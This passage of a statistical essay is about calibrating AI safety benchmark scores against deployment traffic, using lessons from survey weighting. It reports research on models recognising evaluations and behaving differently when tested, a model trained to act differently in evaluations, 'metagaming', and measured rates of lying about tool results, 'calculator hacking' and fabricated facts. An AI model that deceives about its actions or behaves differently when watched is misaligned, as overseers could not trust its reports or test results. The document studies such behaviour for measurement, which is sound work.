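*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) compared three surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. None of the surveys used these counts for weighting.

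| Survey | Respondents per round | Matched variables | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | Age, gender, state, other attributes of Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | Education, race, age, sex, state, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | Age, gender, race, education, region, urban or rural, income, and party in some rounds | 4.2 points |

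Part of the Facebook error came from leaving education out of the weighting. People with no more than a high school education were 39% of adults but 21% of the weighted sample, and they were less likely to have been vaccinated. But Household Pulse matched both education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence, which neither of the two large surveys matched, contributed to the errors.

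They also tested how much of Axios–Ipsos's greater accuracy came from its weights. They took its responses from one week in March and weighted them only by age group and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. The overestimate rose from one point to two, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. Most of the difference must therefore have come from how the surveys found their respondents. Ipsos recruits its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and lends tablets to people who have no internet at home. Smaller surveys were not always accurate, though, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys in the study also missed the official figure.

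An identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows why a quarter of a million responses did not help. Write $\bar{Y}_n$ for the average among the $n$ respondents and $\bar{Y}_N$ for the average in the population of $N$ people. Then

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \hat\rho_{Y,R} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_Y ,$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. $\hat\rho_{Y,R}$ is the correlation between the outcome and $R$, which is 1 for people whose answers the survey recorded and 0 for everyone else. Haziza and Beaumont's formula for the bias of a plain average has the same structure, with the chance of selection in place of actual selection.

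The United States has roughly 255 million adults, so the square root is about 32 for the Facebook survey, and $\sigma_Y$ was close to 0.5. If we ignore the weights, a correlation of only about 0.01 is enough to produce an error of 17 points. In a random sample, the correlation is typically much smaller, around $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.00006.

A larger $n$ reduces the error if the correlation stays the same, but the correlation rises if the survey recruits more people in the same way. Four times as many respondents of the same kind would halve the square root and double the correlation, leaving the bias unchanged. A random sample of about eight people would have had a typical error as large as the Facebook survey's 17 points. In their own calculation, which allows for the weights, Bradley and colleagues found that the equivalent random sample was fewer than ten people in April 2021.

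*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison in India. The Facebook survey there had about 25,000 respondents a week and overestimated first-dose vaccination by 37 points on average between May and September 2021. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week, run by the polling organisation CVoter, overestimated it by 14 points. That error remained even though CVoter had matched age, gender, education, income, social group and rural residence, and its weighted sample was almost identical to the census on the features the researchers could compare.

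Even after weighting, the Indian Facebook survey did not match the population on gender, one of the variables used to compute the weights. Men were 84% of respondents before weighting and 66% after, compared with 52% of adults. Yang and colleagues think this probably happened because Facebook computed its weights from users' profiles, while the researchers checked them against respondents' own answers. The two can differ because people in India often share accounts or give a false gender online. A tester who labels traffic and benchmark prompts with different classifiers could similarly fail to match them on the labeled features.

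Yang and colleagues also found that the Facebook surveys, though biased, estimated changes over time better than overall vaccination rates, and that the American one also estimated the gap between women and men better than overall rates. A constant error cancels out of a difference, as with the length-matched scores for two models. But the errors in the two large American surveys grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 and 14 points in May, so both overstated how fast vaccination was rising.

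### Weak variables and the choice of method

Nguyen and Zhang studied Norwegian surveys for which official registers provide facts about everyone in the sample, including those who don't respond. The registers don't contain the true answers to the survey questions, so the study can show how far weighting moves an estimate but not how much bias is left.

In the labour force survey, registered employment explained 69% of the variation in whether respondents said they were employed, but only 1% of the variation in who responded. Weighting by this variable alone still lowered the estimated employment rate by 1.7 points, in the direction earlier Norwegian research would predict, and cut the variance of the estimate by two thirds. Whether a person had responded in the previous quarter explained 39% of the variation in response but almost none of the variation in employment. Weighting by it moved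 the estimate by 0.55 points and increased the variance by 28%.

Most surveys have nothing as good as an employment register. In the Norwegian survey of living conditions, no available variable explained more than 6% of the variation in difficulty making ends meet, 2% in poor health or 4% in response. Kreuter and Olson think it unlikely that any single variable will correlate highly with both response and all of a survey's main outcomes. They describe earlier work on the American National Election Study, in which researchers added a variable for whether a person had made negative remarks about the survey, which strongly predicted refusal. Adding it changed some estimates substantially and others not at all.

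Nguyen and Zhang's results also qualify Pew's finding that the method hardly matters. Before weighting, 11.2% of respondents to the living conditions survey had difficulty making ends meet. With the same variables, weighting by the estimated chance of response raised this to 13.05%, calibration to 14.2%, and a combination of the two to 14.65%. The methods differed by up to 1.6 points, when the largest adjustment was only 3.5 points, and nobody knows which estimate is closest to the truth.

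The advice to prioritize the choice of variables over the choice of method holds up well across these surveys, but it depends on the samples being only moderately unbalanced. Selection was far more uneven in the invented benchmark, where raking and the squared distance disagreed even when they matched the same totals, and the squared distance once produced a negative failure rate. A safety tester should choose the variables first but still compare methods, because a large disagreement is a sign that the result depends on assumptions about combinations of features.

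### From respondents to prompts

Weighting uses the same arithmetic for prompts as for people, and it fails mainly in the same way, when the sampled members of a group don't represent that group. Pollsters in 2020 may have had the right number of Republicans in their samples, but those Republicans may not have been typical of Republican voters. A benchmark weighted by topic may likewise have the right share of prompts about self-harm, but those prompts may be harder than the ones in deployment traffic.

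Selection into a benchmark, however, depends more closely on the outcome than selection into a survey does. Designers often choose prompts because they expect them to cause failures, whereas people usually decide whether to answer a survey for reasons only indirectly connected with any particular question. Benchmark selection is also far more uneven. In the Norwegian labour force survey, 81% of people with registered jobs responded, compared with 74% of everyone else. In the Indian Facebook survey, an extreme case, graduates were about 19 times as likely as other adults to be in the sample. In the invented benchmark, sensitive adversarial prompts were about 1,100 times as likely to be included as ordinary plain ones.

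Pew's figure of 30% is therefore a poor guide to how much error a tester will remove. Matching topic removed 81% of the absolute error in the worked example because the designers had chosen the prompts in large part by topic. Pollsters seldom have a variable that close to the cause of selection. The remaining error also matters less in most surveys, because the outcomes are common. An error of four points on a vaccination rate of 60% would be tolerable for many purposes. The nearest survey equivalent to a rare failure is Norwegian unemployment, where calibration raised the estimate by a quarter, from 2.45% to about 3.05%. Even that rate is many times higher than the rate of failures Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT traffic.

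A tester has some idea of the direction of the error, because a search for failures usually makes the raw score too high. The direction is harder to predict in American election polling, where Kennedy and colleagues compare which party the polls will favour in a given election to a coin toss.

Meng's identity treats the sample as part of the population, as it is in a survey. It doesn't apply directly to prompts that people wrote for a test, because users might never send some of them. Applying failure rates from these prompts to traffic relies on premise 1.

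In other respects, a developer testing a model is better off than a pollster. A pollster can't make people respond and can match only features recorded in both the survey and some official source. A developer can go back to the stored traffic, label a feature nobody had considered, and measure its share. If the benchmark has too few prompts of some kind, the developer can add more or run the new model on the real conversations. An outside tester who receives only traffic totals has fewer options and, like the pollster, can match only the features someone else chose to count.

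## Errors that no reweighting of the prompts can correct

Even if a developer uses the stored traffic to find and match every prompt feature that affects failures, so that premise 1 holds, the calibrated score can still be wrong. Calibration only changes how much each benchmark prompt counts. It can't add missing prompts, correct a wrong traffic total or change the verdict on a response, so premises 2, 3 and 4 must hold independently of it.

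### Traffic missing from the benchmark

If a group makes up 5% of traffic, the calibration equation requires the weights of that group's prompts in a 1,000-prompt benchmark to add up to 50. A single prompt could meet this requirement with a weight of 50, though the estimate would be very noisy. If the benchmark has no prompts from the group, the weights add up to zero and the equation has no solution.

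The obvious way out is to drop the group and scale the others up to 100%. Write $u$ for the missing group's share of traffic, $F_u$ for the failure rate on it, and $F_c$ for the failure rate on everything else. The deployment rate is $(1-u)F_c + uF_u$ but the expected score is $F_c$, so the remaining bias is

$$u\,(F_c - F_u).$$

The benchmark contains no information about $F_u$. For example, OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia requests, such as making or analysing images, account for 7.8% of messages and are the fastest-growing use. Suppose a text-only benchmark correctly estimates a failure rate of 0.30% on the other 92.2%. With the same benchmark result, the overall deployment failure rate could be 0.43% if the model fails on 2% of multimedia requests, or 0.28% if it never fails on them.

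Merging categories makes the equation solvable but doesn't supply the missing evidence. The tester might combine image requests with creative writing and match their combined share. Her software would report a perfect match, but the stories and poems in the benchmark would have to represent the image requests too. The score would be right only if the model failed as often on image requests as on creative writing.

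With a numeric feature, extrapolation can hide the gap. In the medical conversations of *TAF-MED*, models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first responses and 63.0% of second responses. Suppose a benchmark contained only these responses, and a tester wanted the failure rate for third responses. Positive weights cannot produce an average position of 3 from prompts at positions 1 and 2. Using the squared distance still gives a solution, with a share of −100% for first responses and 200% for second responses. This extends the straight line through the two rates to an estimate of 99.6%. The actual rate for third responses was 53.1%.

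Coverage gaps tend to open when products change. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which studies how people use the company's Claude models, sessions increasingly consist of long-running tasks that the model carries out on its own, and chat transcripts no longer fully capture what people do with AI. A benchmark of single messages contains no such sessions, so reweighting its prompts cannot account for them.

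Deployment simulation avoids most of these gaps. The tester samples real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next response in each, and grades the results. Any kind of past conversation could be selected, so coverage depends largely on sample size. Rare cases can still be missing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have about a 90% chance of containing none. They also warn that old conversations may not elicit misbehaviour that depends on abilities or tools the earlier model lacked.

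### Signs of being a test

The hardest coverage problem is that almost every benchmark prompt may look like a test. To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues took runs of GPT-5.2 from real traffic, simulated deployments and a range of traditional evaluations. They gave the complete record of each run to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which had to classify it as ordinary use or an evaluation.

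The detector classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and a similar share of simulated deployments. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations it wrongly classed as tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

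A tester could try to use the detector's label as a calibration variable. At the bottom of that range, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts would have 11 that don't look like tests. Those 11 would have to represent 94.6% of traffic, so each would get a weight of about 86, and the effective sample size would be 12. At the top of the range, there would be no such prompts, and no weights could solve the equation.

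These figures may not apply to every safety benchmark. The traditional evaluations covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding, mathematics and question answering, but they didn't include a set of harmful requests. A list of blunt requests for weapons instructions is probably easy to recognise as a test. OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts come from real conversations and may look much more natural.

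A more basic objection is that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The detector was given the whole record and asked directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether an interaction is an evaluation does not reveal whether it noticed while answering the original prompt. Even if it did notice, an unevenly distributed feature causes bias only if it changes the failure rate.

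Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) show in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that different signs of awareness can be only loosely connected. They built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were framed as ordinary use or as an evaluation. At the best layer of each of the six open-weight models they studied, the probe ranked a random prompt from an honesty benchmark as more test-like than a random real chat prompt more than 70% of the time.

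Yet the models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of responses to the benchmark, and the models were hardly more likely to mention it on the prompts that the probe rated most test-like (the correlation never reached 0.19). Heidari and colleagues say that their results don't establish that the models adapt their behaviour to tests. Their two sets of prompts also differed in topic, style and length, though the way the probe was built makes it less likely that it was detecting those differences.

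Williams and colleagues' second measure partly answers the objection. A monitor flagged explicit statements in GPT-5.2's reasoning that it was in an alignment evaluation. These appeared in 1.20% of samples in one group of alignment tests and 26.80% in the other, but in only 0.018% of production traffic. GPT-5.2 made these statements without being asked, so in these cases it evidently did consider the possibility while answering. On a third measure, "metagaming", or reasoning about how others will check or score the work, appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment samples and 0.12% of production traffic. Monitors also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. This is the closest these measurements come to showing a change in behaviour, but it still depends on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

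Experiments that raise or lower models' awareness of being tested have given mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes work in which researchers did this by altering models' internal activity. Safety-related behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. Other researchers inserted or deleted thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning. This changed the rate of covert actions in one study, but in another it changed the answers of open-weight models little or not at all. Models that more often voice this awareness tend to behave more safely.

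A model can also change its behaviour during an evaluation without remarking that it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, during evaluations and to leave them out in deployment. In some cases, the model added the hints without writing anything about an evaluation. This shows only that such behaviour is possible, since the researchers had trained the model to do it.

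Suppose GPT-5.2 behaved perfectly in the 26.8% of responses where it said it was being tested, that those responses would otherwise have failed at the average rate, and that nothing else changed. By this rough calculation, the test would give a failure rate about a quarter too low. The error could be much larger if unspoken awareness had the same effect. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

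An error of this kind would usually make a model look safer than it is, while choosing difficult prompts makes it look less safe. The two errors can cancel, as those from length and wording did earlier. A tester who corrects for difficulty but not for test awareness may therefore get a score that makes the model look too safe, and she could not detect this from the benchmark.

Simulated deployments look like the best remedy so far, since all three measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their production values. But in that comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models can distinguish their own past output from inserted or edited text better than chance, so the new model might recognize the simulation. Reassuringly, Williams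 and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it voiced awareness in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 in production.

### Who knows the traffic totals

Premise 3 requires the right traffic totals. If the tester uses a share $\hat t_g$ for group $g$ when the true share is $t_g$, the score is off by

$$\sum_g \left(\hat t_g - t_g\right) f_g .$$

An error in a prompt type's estimated share of traffic therefore matters in proportion to the model's failure rate on that type. In the first worked example, jailbreak attempts made up 0.5% of traffic and the model failed on 30% of them. Overestimating their share as 1%, and reducing the share of ordinary requests to match, would raise the score from 0.335% to 0.484%, an increase of 45%. Shifting the same half a percentage point from ordinary to sensitive prompts would raise it by only 3%. Accurate totals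 matter most for rare and dangerous kinds of prompt, which published statistics tend to measure badly or omit.

Only the companies that run the models can count their traffic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on real use, and that outsiders have to choose between analyses that answer a lab's own questions and public datasets that overrepresent casual use.

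Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated on 26 October 2026, which covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI says it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. The documentation of the first release lists seven topics: writing, practical guidance, seeking information, technical help, multimedia, self-expression, and everything else. Other labels record whether a message relates to work and whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or expressing something.

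None of these seven topics is specific to harmful or adversarial requests. A question about medication would probably fall under practical guidance, along with requests for workout plans, so a tester who matched all seven topics could still have far too many dangerous prompts in each.

OpenAI's published shares are also too coarse to measure rare categories. OpenAI draws on 100,000 messages a month, adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, and rounds each share to the nearest 0.1%. Yu and colleagues put self-harm at 0.05% of WildChat conversations. Even if OpenAI published a self-harm category, a share that small would appear as either zero or twice its true size.

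In the sample for July 2024 to December 2025, OpenAI left out people who reported an age under 18, users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. People who persistently try to get around a model's safeguards are presumably more likely than others to be banned, so their prompts are probably underrepresented in the published totals.

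Anthropic's figures have similar limits. Its June 2026 report sorts conversations by purpose (work, personal or coursework) and by more than 30 kinds of output. The most common outputs are explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). In describing its analysis tool, Anthropic says that it withholds topics with too few users or conversations, to avoid exposing individuals. This removes the sort of rare topic that a safety tester needs.

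In spring 2026 Anthropic also let three outside research groups design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations. Anthropic shared most categories that revealed misuse, but altered or removed those that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. That is a small loss for most research, but it would have kept a tester from measuring the share of jailbreak attempts.

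A developer has better information about its own traffic, but not necessarily about all of it. Williams and colleagues' sample had no Enterprise, API, temporary-chat or file-attachment traffic, so totals from it could be wrong for those kinds of use. Users may well choose temporary chats for matters they consider sensitive. If so, leaving those chats out would affect safety totals more than most other totals.

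### Errors in feature labels

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so the totals come from automatic classifiers. Even an accurate classifier can give a badly wrong estimate of a rare feature's share, because its mistakes on common prompts can outnumber the prompts that have the feature.

In an invented case, wording is the only feature that affects failures. Adversarial prompts make up 1% of traffic and half of the benchmark. The model fails on 10% of adversarial prompts and 0.1% of plain ones, so its failure rate in deployment is 0.199%. The classifier flags 90% of adversarial prompts and 2% of plain ones, so it is right on about 98% of traffic. It flags $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 99\% = 2.88\%$ of traffic as adversarial, nearly three times the true share.

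| How the tester labels wording | Traffic share used | Calibrated score | Score divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly in both sets | 1.00% | 0.199% | 1.0 |
| Classifier on traffic, correct labels on benchmark | 2.88% | 0.385% | 1.9 |
| Classifier on both sets | 2.88% | 1.27% | 6.4 |

Using the same classifier on both sets makes the error much larger here, even though it ensures that the label means the same thing in each. The adversarial prompts that the classifier misses make up 9% of the unflagged prompts in the benchmark but only 0.1% of those in traffic. Calibration scales up the whole unflagged group to represent 97% of traffic, so the missed prompts get about 90 times the weight they should. Premise 1 is true for the actual wording of the prompts but false for the classifier's label.

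If the tester knows the classifier's error rates, she can calculate the true share. She subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and divides by the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate: $(2.88 - 2)/(90 - 2) = 1\%$. She can then label the benchmark by hand, which is feasible for a thousand prompts. But when the feature is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If she believed the false-alarm rate was 2.5% instead of 2%, she would estimate the share at 0.43%.

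Measuring the false-alarm rate requires someone to check labels against real conversations, and privacy rules often prevent this. In Anthropic's pilot, Claude answered a question about every conversation and the tool grouped the answers. Anthropic found that badly worded questions could put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because no one could read the originals. The outside groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. So a classifier's error rates on a public dataset may differ from those on the traffic whose totals the tester needs.

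### Drift within a deployment

A traffic total that is correct for one period can also be wrong for the period the tester wants to forecast. Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Suppose a model failed on 0.5% of personal conversations and 0.1% of others. Its failure rate would rise from 0.24% on weekdays to almost 0.30% at weekends, without any change in the model.

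Slower changes in traffic add up over months. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic on Claude.ai in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). OpenAI reports that in France and Czechia, the share of ChatGPT messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. Seegmiller and Preum found that WildChat prompts were less alike the further apart in time they were sent.

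Williams and colleagues looked for drift in the failure rates themselves. They compared how much the rates varied from week to week within a deployment with how much they changed from one model's deployment to the next. The weekly variation was larger for the median category of misbehaviour, but smaller for the categories that changed most.

Some of this variation may not come from users, because OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) and made other adjustments during the deployments. If users were the main cause, a tester should take traffic totals from the most recent weeks available. Williams and colleagues used long windows, and later thought that recent data might have been better. The GPT-5.2 conversations available for forecasting GPT-5.4 dated from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the winter holidays,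 while the outcomes came from two weeks in March.

### The same system in the test and in production

The strongest evidence on premise 4 comes from Williams and colleagues' division of their forecast error into a prompt part and an environment part. Write $r(5.4)$ for the rate of some misbehaviour when users talked to GPT-5.4 in production. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations in the test environment, which was the forecast, and $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it continued conversations from its own deployment there. Then

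$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} .$$

The first factor on the right compares two sets of prompts in the same environment, and the second compares two environments on conversations from the same deployment. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

Reweighting can change only the first factor. With a perfect test environment, the largest error across the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold. The largest actual error was 21-fold, and the test environment was the main source of most of the largest errors.

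That 21-fold error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the production rate was 35.2. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would continue would have been much closer. Since the choice of prompts accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5, the environment alone must have made the predicted rate at least eight times too low.

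Reweighting prompts can't correct errors caused by differences between the test environment and deployment. If the test browser didn't work, the model couldn't misuse it, so the rate of calculator hacking would be zero in every group of prompts and under any weighting. If the browser worked but differed from the real one, a tester could get the right overall rate by giving arithmetic questions many times their share of traffic. But she would need to know that rate in advance, and the same weights would distort the estimates for every other category.

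The small prompt factor doesn't mean that the choice of prompts is generally unimportant, since both sets of conversations came from ordinary traffic. A benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts can have a far larger prompt error, in addition to any error from the environment.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their sampling pipeline differed from the one in production, a problem they have since addressed. Other mismatches are harder to remove. A coding agent may edit files, query a database and send requests over a network, and each result depends on the state of systems outside the conversation. Rebuilding that state exactly is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

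They solved this by having another language model simulate the tools, and tried it on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. The original session helps the simulator reproduce unexpected tool failures, such as a lost connection, which often lead models to misbehave. A simulator whose tools always worked would probably make the model look safer than it is.

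In a test of realism, a version of GPT-5.4 saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, almost the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also had similar misalignment rates in the simulation and in real internal use. The second result is more relevant, since a simulation could look convincing and still change how often the model fails.

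A mismatch can also build up over a conversation. Deployment simulation replaces only the next response, so users never react to what the new model writes. If the new model is more likely to comply with a dubious request, real users might press further, but the stored conversations would not contain those messages. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, so this effect may be small in ordinary chat.

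### The same grader

Two graders can judge the same response differently, and their errors are large relative to the failures that testers look for. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.3% and both graders catch every failure, but the benchmark grader also wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and the production grader wrongly flags 0.1%. Even if the prompts were perfectly matched, the calibrated score would be 1.30% and the measured production rate 0.40%. If the benchmark grader's false-alarm rate is the same for every kind of prompt, no choice of positive weights can bring the benchmark score below 1%.

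Using one grader in both settings, as Williams and colleagues did, removes this difference. The score then estimates how often that grader would flag a failure in production. Estimating the true failure rate also requires correcting for the grader's mistakes. The same grader can also reach different verdicts from different evidence. OpenAI's graders for deceptive behaviour, for example, read the model's private reasoning, which outside testers normally can't see.

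Graders also change over time. OpenAI revised its graders after publishing GPT-5's original safety results, so Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's scores on the difficult prompts before comparing them with later models' scores.

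## Safety scores compared with rates in real traffic

Researchers have so far tested the two halves of the procedure separately. Some weighted benchmark scores by how common each kind of prompt is in real conversations but had no production failure rates to check the results against. OpenAI checked forecasts against production failure rates but did not weight the prompts.

### Weighting harm categories by how common they are

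The "calibrated frequency" that Yu and colleagues propose is calibration on a single feature, the category of harm. They computed it for 20 models, taking failure rates from AIR 2024 and category shares from WildChat. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results only illustrate the method. For Claude 3 Haiku, the calculation is:

| Harm category | Failure rate on AIR 2024 | Share of WildChat | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
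|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

These figures come from the paper's full table of models. The shorter table in its main text swaps the refusal rates and estimates for violence and sexual content, which is why the two products didn't match earlier.

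The failure rates differ by a factor of about nine, and the estimates by a factor of about a thousand. Sexual content accounts for 90% of the total, mainly because it is much more common in WildChat than the other three categories.

The self-harm estimate rests on very little data. Every self-harm refusal rate among the 20 models is a multiple of 1/90, so the benchmark probably has 90 such prompts, and Claude 3 Haiku failed on two of them. The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is then about 0.3% to 8%, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 4 failures per 100,000 queries. The calculation also treats ambiguous responses as failures. AIR 2024 gives them a middle score, but the refusal rate counts only clear refusals.

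Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models. It always does within one category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. But ranking models by the sum of the four estimates gives a different order from ranking them by AIR 2024's overall refusal rate. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, rises from seventh to third, and Claude 3 Opus falls from second to fifth.

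That comparison isn't direct, because the overall rate covers many more categories. With equal weights on the same four categories, Claude 3 Opus ranks third and Llama 3 8B fourth. The weighting therefore moves Opus down two places to fifth and Llama up one place to third. It also moves the oldest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from tenth to thirteenth. These effects are modest, and the weighted order is close to the order for sexual content alone.

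Yu and colleagues did not test whether premise 1 holds within these categories, and earlier work they cite gives a reason to doubt it. In that work, prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct clusters, such as operational planning and role-play, and some benign prompts also drew harmful responses. The four categories make up only 6.9% of WildChat, and the calculation leaves out any failures on the other 93%.

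In another example, they estimate the yearly copyright liability of a platform with a thousand daily users, starting from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate when a jailbreak template contains a copyright request. That rate should be multiplied by the share of queries that are both jailbreaks and copyright requests. Nobody has that figure, so they had to use the share of all jailbreaks, about 1% of WildChat (9,845 of 1,039,785 queries). Their estimate is around $10,000 a year. If only one jailbreak in 20 concerned copyright, it would be $500, before counting any plain requests for copyrighted text.

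### Adolescent mental health

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers to test more recent models. In some scenarios the teenager states the problem outright, and in others they hint at it, present it as role-play or reveal it over several messages. A language model graded the responses on five aspects of counselling competence. Its grades matched an expert's exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items.

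The calculation that turns failure rates into numbers of conversations starts from an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice. It multiplies this by an assumed number of conversations per month, each product's reach, and the prevalence of each problem in a national survey. By this calculation, ChatGPT gives about 100,000 responses a month on self-injury that show too little empathy or understanding, or 4.2% of conversations on that subject. For suicide attempts that cause injury, the estimated potential harm is 14 times as high for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol as for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5.

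The 14-fold difference in estimated harm comes from market share. Both models fell below the standard in 12.5% of cases, but the calculation gives ChatGPT a 59% share and Claude 3%, so ChatGPT has about 20 times as many monthly interactions. Its estimated harm per interaction is about a third lower than Claude's. The figures for Google's gemini-3.6-flash are inconsistent. Its 10% share should give about 7,800 interactions a month at the rate used for ChatGPT, but the table lists 14,000.

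The survey also measures how many teenagers have a problem, which may be a poor estimate of how many conversations are about it. A teenager who has attempted suicide might discuss it with a chatbot every night or never mention it. Yu and colleagues present the results as possible exposure and did not compare them with real conversations.

### Forecasts from deployment simulation

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it graded production traffic after each release the same way it graded the simulated responses. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across the roughly 1.3 million conversations described earlier. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine are mostly deception or shortcuts, such as inventing a tool's result. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before any member had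 looked at the outcomes.

Across the 60 combinations of model and category, the forecasts and the production rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation comes from the large differences between categories. In 322 of every 100,000 production responses, GPT-5.4 presented something as true despite signs in its reasoning that it wasn't. It mentioned being evaluated in only 2.2 of every 100,000. Any forecast that gets the common and rare categories roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's production rates. The median error is roughly 1.5-fold for both.

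The simulation is more useful when a rate changes. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
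| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the previous model's rate could not have shown. Its predictions were closer to the rates in real traffic than the previous model's rates were in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. The simulation adds some error, mostly from the test environment, and this outweighs the benefit when rates change little.

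Williams and colleagues registered three predictions in advance. They expected the simulation to beat the previous model's rates, and to beat estimates based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the collections of difficult prompts described earlier. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. The analysis went through three versions, and Williams and colleagues report all of them:

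| Version | Against previous rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The data never supported the prediction about previous rates. The result depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts, where the simulation did badly. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average score. A copying error initially hid this weakness by recording GPT-5.2's rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

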